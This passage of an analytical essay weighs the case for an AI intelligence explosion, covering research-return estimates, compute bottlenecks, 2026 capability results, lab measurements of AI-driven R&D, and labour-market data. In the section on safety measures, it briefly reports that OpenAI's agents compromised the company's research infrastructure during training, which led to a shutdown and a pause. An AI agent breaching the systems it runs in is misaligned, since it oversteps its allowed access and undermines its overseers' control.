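Thorstad is right that Good, Chalmers and Bostrom did not supply that evidence, but stronger claims need more evidence. Bostrom's claim about 18 months needs a great deal. Chalmers's claim about superintelligence within centuries needs much less, since ordinary exponential growth, or even slower growth, could be enough. A system could also greatly exceed the best humans in nearly every field without being a thousand times more intelligent, and it is unclear what that multiple would mean. Thorstad's argument is therefore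 stronger against a sudden explosion than against superintelligence.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy ones are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for each billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15%. His most relevant example is computer chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from whoever is working on it.

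The best reply is that all of this can be true, and ideas can get much harder to find, without preventing an explosion. Chip density doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, assuming a doubling every two years, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Output therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort, so r was about five. If chips had been doing the research, in proportion to the number of transistors on them, progress would have accelerated despite the fall in productivity. An explosion depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

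In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this reasoning to AI in a report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argued that once AI could do all the work of AI researchers, better software might cause an intelligence explosion even without more chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden also accounted for the initial speed-up from automation, the losses from having many researchers work in parallel, and how much software could improve before reaching its limits. They thought there was about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

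Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, have also estimated r. Ege Erdil and colleagues used data from computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used data from language models and computer vision. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected these estimates and added a new one.

| Source | Evidence | Best estimate of r | Range |
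|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several kinds of software | Not given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

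Most of the best estimates are slightly above one, and most of the ranges extend below it. Given these figures, Thorstad's claim that diminishing returns make an explosion improbable is too strong, and so is Good's claim that one would "unquestionably" happen. The estimates may also be too high. They mostly compare progress with the growth in research staff, who also had much more computing power for experiments each year. If the extra computing caused part of the progress, the returns to research labour alone are lower than the table's estimates.

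Tadepalli also corrects a weakness in the earlier models, which assume that enough poor researchers can equal one excellent researcher. By that logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, meaning how much work AI does per unit of computation on tasks it can already perform, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can perform at all. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, progress is limited by the tasks that human researchers still have to do. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of computing is spread over more and more tasks, leaving too little for each.

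Tadepalli estimates capability from the growth in AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that a system completes half the time. The estimated return is 3.45, well above the threshold of one. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, so efficiency is the likelier obstacle. Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the plausible range of each input, and both returns exceeded one in 49% of them. This result depends on which ranges Tadepalli judged plausible, so it is not the probability of an explosion, but it does show that the published evidence fits either outcome about equally well. Better data on efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than better data on all the other inputs together.

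### Bottlenecks and the supply of computing

The slowest essential part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. Thorstad borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth. The whole algorithm can then become at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects self-improvement to meet many such obstacles, including mining, factory construction and algorithms that are already close to the best possible.

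Even a tenfold acceleration would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. The slow part may also shrink, and if AI takes over nine-tenths of it, the limit rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Tadepalli's high estimate for capability is a reason to think that AI could quickly take over tasks that only humans can do now. But Tadepalli left out computing power, a potential bottleneck on training and experiments, so the estimate is no reason to expect that bottleneck to ease.

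AI researchers need computing to test their ideas, often by training trial models. Suppose research output F depends on labour L and computing K in equal weight:

F = (0.5·K^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.5·L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of computing with more thought, or the reverse. If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to

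F = 2KL / (K + L)

With one unit of labour and one of computing, output is 1. With the same computing, ten units of labour raise output to 1.82 and a hundred raise it to 1.98, but no amount of labour raises it above 2. An AI company that gained an unlimited number of free, brilliant researchers but no more chips would at most double its research output.

When σ is below one, that limit is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which rises from 2 at σ = 0.5 to 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. When σ is one or more, there is no limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if σ is below one, software alone can cause an explosion only if each discovery makes further discoveries so much easier that human researchers could have caused one by themselves. They find that fairly implausible, so the likelihood of a software-only explosion depends heavily on whether σ is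 below one.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages during those years. If companies responded by buying disproportionately more computing for each researcher, the two are good substitutes. They estimated σ at 2.58, high enough that computing would not be a bottleneck.

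They then repeated the calculation, assuming that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest models. Those models had grown so much that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing got cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

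The data are too weak to choose between these results. There are only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate from Epoch AI put experiments at about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, with only 10% for final training runs. The gap is large, though the two sources may define research differently.

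The disagreement is about how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. If researchers can learn what they need from models a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. A fixed advantage of this kind would not remove the compute bottleneck in the long run, but AI that kept getting better at designing small, informative experiments might. However, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been faster for the largest models than for small ones, which suggests that some improvements help only at a scale that requires more chips. The compute bottleneck is the strongest objection to a software-only explosion, though progress may still accelerate greatly before compute limits it.

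### Physical limits

Thorstad also argues that finite resources and the laws of physics would slow growth. His main example is that packing more transistors onto a chip is getting harder. Such limits matter more to Kurzweil's argument than to the argument for a software-only explosion, in which AI finds better ways to use existing chips.

Software has limits too, but nobody knows where they are. Cunningham and colleagues note that code already running at half the best possible speed can only get twice as fast, but that other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude. The human brain learns to speak from far less language than AI needs, which is evidence that AI could still become much more efficient. Chalmers thought it unlikely that human intelligence was close to the limits set by physics. If he is right, those limits would stop an intelligence explosion only after AI had passed the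 human level.

Practical limits could matter sooner. To go beyond software improvements, companies need land, electricity and public consent for data centres. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Weak returns to computing power

Thorstad also objects that large increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in ability. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

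Whether progress looks exponential depends largely on the choice of scale. In the Elo ratings given to chess and Go players, every extra 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds. The percentage of problems a program solves cannot grow exponentially for long, because it stops at 100. But changing the scale does not support the argument for an intelligence explosion, which depends on how much extra AI research a more capable system can do. Neither Elo ratings nor transistor counts measure that.

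Good's conclusion holds only if the strengths of all the links in the feedback loop multiply to more than one, and Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate those strengths directly. They put the return to research at about one, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They then estimated how much efficiency adds to ability, using an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. A 2.7-fold increase in effective computing, from either more chips or better algorithms, adds about 6.5 points to the index. So the loop sustains itself only if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

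Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Anthropic's best publicly available model had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI seemed to give engineers little or no help. By spring 2026 the company's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point because 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. With that figure, the strengths multiply to a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overstated the benefit, which would make the loop even weaker. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones.

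This result does not contradict Tadepalli's. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop was already strong enough to sustain itself, and the answer so far is probably not. Tadepalli asks whether it would become strong enough as AI took over more of the work, and so far it seems that it might.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not produce superintelligence. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as making a program run faster. Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration confined to such tasks more likely in the near term than a general one. The acceleration could also be brief. If training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI learns to do one of them for almost nothing, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling. A superintelligence has to exceed people in nearly every field, including those where feedback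 takes years and the only data come from the physical world. An explosion in AI research would produce one only if skill at improving algorithms carried over to those fields, and nobody has yet measured how well it does.

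## What AI systems had shown by the end of 2026

An AI could surpass people in many fields without helping to build better AI, or speed up AI research while remaining poor at most other things. By the end of 2026 there was strong evidence that AI exceeded people in some fields. The evidence that it was speeding up its own development is harder to interpret, partly because most of it comes from companies' measurements of themselves.

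### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, which would mean that the prime numbers stay about as close to their expected density as they can. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks. Alpöge steered the search, while Claude proposed and developed arguments. He wrote in a note, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

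The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks the steps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Lean's community certified the proof the next day.

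ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, as saying that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was very likely correct but that no human understood it yet. Alpöge admitted that he didn't understand all of its arguments. A version more than 200 times shorter, at 76,000 lines, followed on 25 November. Claude had help from a professional who knew where to look, so the proof doesn't show that it could run a mathematical research programme alone. But Claude did most of the final work on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years.

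Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about the speed of matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω arithmetic operations when n is very large. The method students learn has ω = 3. Decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2, the lowest possible because the answer has n² entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved the true value is exactly 9/4. The company had published the faster method in October, and the November paper proved that no method has a lower exponent.

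### Medicine, forecasting and puzzles

Microsoft called its October announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The underlying study, published in *Science*, compared an AI system called MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both asked questions and ordered tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could consult reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

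The margins are large, but the physicians were generalists, and patients with rare diseases usually end up with specialists. The study therefore shows that the AI is much better than an ordinary doctor at diagnosing difficult cases, but it does not show that the AI is better than the best doctor for each disease. Simulated cases also leave out the physical examination.

AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in spring 2025.

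AI caught up even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a test that requires players to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading AI models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Changing the setup made a difference of about 30 points, so a single score can mislead. Because people could already solve every puzzle, even a perfect score shows only that AI has matched people on this test, not that it has surpassed them.

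### Physical skill and judgement

AI is weaker at controlling a body. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model was again GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is impressive for a model built mainly for text, but a human worker who failed that often would not be hired. The result fits Moravec's observation from the 1980s that it is easier to give computers the reasoning of an adult than the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

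Judgement is another weak point. In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, included tasks in its tests that have no answer a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that developers use reinforcement learning to train models on problems with checkable answers, and good judgement is hard to reward automatically.

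A superintelligence would have to greatly exceed the best humans in nearly every field. Today's systems may meet that standard in parts of mathematics, and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers them superhuman at breaking into computer systems. They are about as good as the best people at forecasting and worse at designing useful research. Even if walking and grasping don't count because they aren't intellectual skills, Bostrom's list of the fields that matter included general wisdom and social skills, and no test yet compares AI with the best humans at either. So the systems of 2026 are not superintelligent, though some of their abilities far exceed any human's.

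### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon has become the most widely quoted measure of progress towards automated research. METR first records how long skilled people take to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the tasks to an AI and fits a curve to the successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance that the AI succeeds at a task that takes a person t hours, and b is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the chance is one half.

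In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year.

A model with a horizon of 27 hours fails half the time on tasks of that length, so it can't be trusted with them. If b is 1, the same model would succeed 80% of the time on 6.75-hour tasks and 99% of the time on 16-minute tasks. Those shorter lengths matter more for work in which mistakes have serious consequences.

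The exact horizon is also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a blogger, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human task times, which often come from only a few people. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so an estimated horizon of 27 hours could really be between about 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A remaining possible bias is that METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also alter the doubling time.

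Better measurements will be expensive. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, which is too short to test today's models. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If horizons keep doubling every few months, METR will need tasks that take people weeks.

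### Test tasks and real work

OpenAI has published success rates for the tasks its researchers give to AI agents. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), covered January to July. The figures below come from its November update of the same name (2026) and count tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
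| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could handle at a given success rate had therefore at least roughly doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. The agents' success rate varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

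These results are much weaker than METR's. An agent that succeeds slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours has a horizon of perhaps two hours, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate. He calculates that agents reach that rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmark trends are 33 and 41 times longer.

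Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to a task, while an expert who knows the code might finish it up to ten times faster. Real requests can also be vague or impossible. If one request in ten fails for that reason, an agent has to succeed at about 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so the 80% figures probably understate what agents can do. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for this, but the size of the adjustment is a matter of judgement. He is right that forecasters shouldn't treat test horizons as the length of office tasks that AI can take over. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. Four months is a short period, but if the gap continues to widen, it will be a serious problem for forecasts based on METR's chart.

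### How much of the research AI does

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a different kind of measure, the share of AI research and development that AI performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it leads, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

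Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic's own models did the rating, using internal records such as Slack messages. The company acknowledged the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic also said other AI companies could regularly publish comparable figures.

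Claude's 26% share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did that share instantly and nothing else changed, the whole job would take 74% as long, so work would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people still have to check what it does.

OpenAI counted running time instead. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's activity. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output for each human day, but the measure doesn't cover output. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach still adds a full agent-workday to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*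 describes the figure more carefully, as the amount of work researchers hand over, not the number of researchers agents could replace.

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the preceding months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced.

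People also supplied most of the ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. Some of them said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed two months later, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are recollections from a small group, but there is little other evidence on where the ideas come from. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

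### Whether progress has sped up

If AI is accelerating AI research, models should be improving faster than before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues also used, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, five points above GPT-6 Astra and ahead of the trend. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index.

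That is faster, but not dramatically so, and it fits METR's results. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so a doubling every 3.6 months would mean about 17 points a year. Both measures rely heavily on problems with checkable answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that other abilities may not have accelerated in the same way.

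The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that charting AI capability runs into the problem Chalmers noticed with measuring intelligence. Test scores can rank models but can't establish how much better one is than another, so the slope of the chart may mean little. Converting points into computing power gives them a more definite meaning. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that developers would gain 14 points a year by multiplying effective computing by about 8.5 each year. This measures the computing needed to reproduce the progress, but not how much more useful the models are.

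The most direct investigation was by four METR researchers, who worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed staff and saw unreleased models' results and data on the company's model training and computing use. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main conclusion, that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. On the company's own index, the pace had risen by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Taken at face value, that means the use of AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

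Outsiders can't properly check how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of the conclusions but says it is hard to say exactly how large the speedup is.

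Other factors may explain some of the acceleration. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which is easier than advancing the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the increase. METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause, and it had seen data that the economists had not. But it conceded that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

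Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, some said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, and its 2025 trial supports that caution. Experienced programmers in the trial took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of the time, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

Even an accurate figure for individual speed would not be enough to determine how fast the company advances. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity earlier in the year, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if people worked five times faster. With the staff's figure of 12, Anthropic's estimate implies less than a doubling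 and Redwood's implies more than a doubling, so METR's result of about two doesn't clearly support either.

Code output shows a similar pattern. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer's daily contribution was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Progress only roughly doubled in that time, so most of that code must have gone into work that wasn't holding progress back, or been worth less per line than what people used to write.

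The evidence therefore indicates that work at one company has sped up, perhaps by a factor of two, on tasks that a computer can check. It doesn't show whether the pace will keep rising, which depends on the exponent k in the growth equation. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that there wasn't enough evidence to forecast the course of automated AI research, and that an intelligence explosion might be hard to detect or rule out in advance. The companies have since published more data, but they still choose what to release.

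### Testing, money and mathematical limits

Bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad described have begun to appear. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code. Scientists in other fields describe a similar shift, with testing and checking becoming the bottleneck as some stages of research got easier. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

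Scientists with a growing backlog of hypotheses can test the best ones first, so the backlog doesn't mean that science has slowed down. The survey relies on scientists' own estimates of the time they save, which may be as unreliable as the programmers' estimates were. But it suggests that an AI with excellent ideas about biology would still have to wait for cells to grow. AI research has an advantage here because most of its experiments run on computers, although those computers are expensive and in short supply.

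Safety measures also take time. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service it used to train agents, after discovering that the agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it suspended reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on Astra, and the computing devoted to models of that class fell by a further 59% in a week. Researchers switched to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model may therefore slow work on that model without slowing the company much. Pachocki nonetheless expects confidence in monitoring to become the main limit on progress.

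Progress also depends on heavy spending. According to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. By late October, according to a Bloomberg count, those four companies and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, mostly on data centres, equipment, energy and long leases. Because of the building boom, Alphabet and Meta are spending more cash than they bring in.

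Spending can't keep growing by 80% a year for long. Four more years at that rate would take the four companies to nearly $8 trillion a year, about a quarter of the present American economy. Much of the progress so far has come from larger budgets, though charts that show ability rising steadily don't show how much each year's improvement cost. If computing grows more slowly before AI can make up the difference with better algorithms, the trends in time horizons and test scores will probably slow too.

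OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication shows that some algorithms can be improved only up to a limit. Large language models multiply matrices with roughly 10,000 rows. At that size, ignoring constant factors, reducing the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 cuts the computation by a factor of about three. An exponent of 2 would cut it by another factor of ten, but the proof rules that out. Even a superintelligence couldn't get around this limit, because the proof covers every possible method, including undiscovered ones.

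However, this lower limit applies to only one operation. An AI could still design a network that needs fewer multiplications, learns from less data or stores its numbers in fewer bits. Nobody has proved a comparable limit on how efficiently a machine can learn. Thorstad was right that self-improvement would run into algorithms that are already the best possible, but the matrix result is no reason to think AI as a whole is close to such a limit.

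### Older predictions

In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of neural networks, wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall. Progress since then has refuted him, even allowing for the weaknesses of the tests. Also in 2022, he listed five things he thought AI would be unable to do in 2029. One was converting any proof in the mathematical literature from ordinary language into a form that a computer could check. The 17 million lines of Lean behind the Riemann proof don't strictly meet that description, since they began as a new proof rather than someone else's paper. But they make it very hard to believe that AI will still be unable to do this in 2029.

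Other sceptical claims have held up better. Marcus also predicted that in 2029 AI would not be able to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. A language model that fails 39 times in 100 with a simulated body is far from that, and a real kitchen adds wet floors, hot oil and drawers that stick. OpenAI's own records confirm that critics were also right to say models would do much worse at messy work than at tidy tests. That gap may close as models improve, but developers can't close it through training as easily as they did in mathematics, because no program can check whether a research question was worth asking.

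## How more capable AI could come to replace people

AI can outperform people at a task without replacing them. Computers have played chess better than any human for roughly twenty years, yet people still earn a living from chess. AI could replace people if employers stopped hiring them, if institutions stopped depending on them, or if AI took control, either by force or because people let it. Software copies of people could also take over the work. Each of these requires more than capable AI, and only some of the further steps have happened.

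### Work and wages

Even if AI did every job better than people, they would not necessarily be out of work. The reason is comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why countries trade. Suppose an hour of computing produces 100 contracts or 20 lesson plans, while an hour of human work produces one contract or one lesson plan. The AI is better at both, but each lesson plan it writes takes time in which it could have written five contracts, while a person gives up only one. If computing is scarce, more gets produced in total when people write some of the lesson plans.

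Comparative advantage guarantees that people can do something useful, but not that they can live on the pay. No employer will pay a person more than it costs to have AI do the same work, so

w ≤ p × h

Here w is the hourly wage, p is the price of an hour of computing, and h is the computing time AI needs to do an hour of human work. In the example, h is one-twentieth of an hour for lesson plans. If computing costs $200 an hour, a person can earn at most $10 an hour. If it costs $2, the limit is ten cents. If the price halved every sixteen months, as on Kurzweil's chart, the limit would fall tenfold in about four and a half years. Better algorithms would lower it further by reducing h.

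Wages collapse only if three conditions hold. First, AI and robots must be able to do nearly all paid work, because otherwise people can move into the remaining jobs, which may pay better than before. Second, companies must be able to build computers and robots fast enough to keep their price falling. If demand for AI exceeds supply, the price stays high. Third, customers must not care whether a person does the work, though they evidently do care when it comes to chess players and priests.

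Horses met these conditions. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960. Horses could still do some work, but not enough of it paid for their feed. Unlike horses, people can own shares and vote. Pensioners already live without wages, so a society could in principle support everyone from the profits of AI. Whether it would do so depends on who owns the machines and who controls the government.

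### The labour figures of late 2026

AI already does some paid tasks more cheaply than people, but overall employment has not collapsed. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that American unemployment fell to 4.0% in November, the lowest rate since January 2025, although employers cut 6,000 jobs. Hourly wages were 3% higher than a year earlier, the smallest rise in almost six years.

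The low unemployment rate is less reassuring than it looks, because it leaves out people who aren't looking for work, and 178,000 people left the workforce that month. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) links the fall from 4.5% a year earlier to a smaller workforce, after retirements and a crackdown on immigration. It adds that the labour market has been virtually closed to young Americans.

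Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The bank also estimates that data-centre building has added 319,000 construction jobs above the industry's trend since 2022. Monthly counts of AI layoffs vary widely, with the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recording 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November.

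These counts depend on what employers choose to say. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that executives often blame AI for job cuts they make for financial reasons. When the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February, its founder credited AI, but the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was short of money. New York State's form for mass layoffs has a box for companies to tick if AI is involved. By late May only one company had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers.

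The counts also leave out jobs that companies never fill. An employer that needs fewer people can stop replacing those who leave, and the clearest effects of AI are on hiring. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that American call-centre employment is 39% below its trend. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but by about three percentage points a year less than it would have without AI.

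In an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries, 11% of the firms that used AI had reduced their staff in the past year, compared with 12% of those that didn't. Firms that adopt AI may be healthier to begin with, which would hide some job losses. Among employers that said AI had played a part in their cuts, 47% said inexperienced staff had suffered more, and 9% said the opposite.

Goldman expects AI to displace about 9% of American workers over a decade, and more quickly if a recession forces companies to cut costs, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026). Many of the displaced workers would find other jobs.

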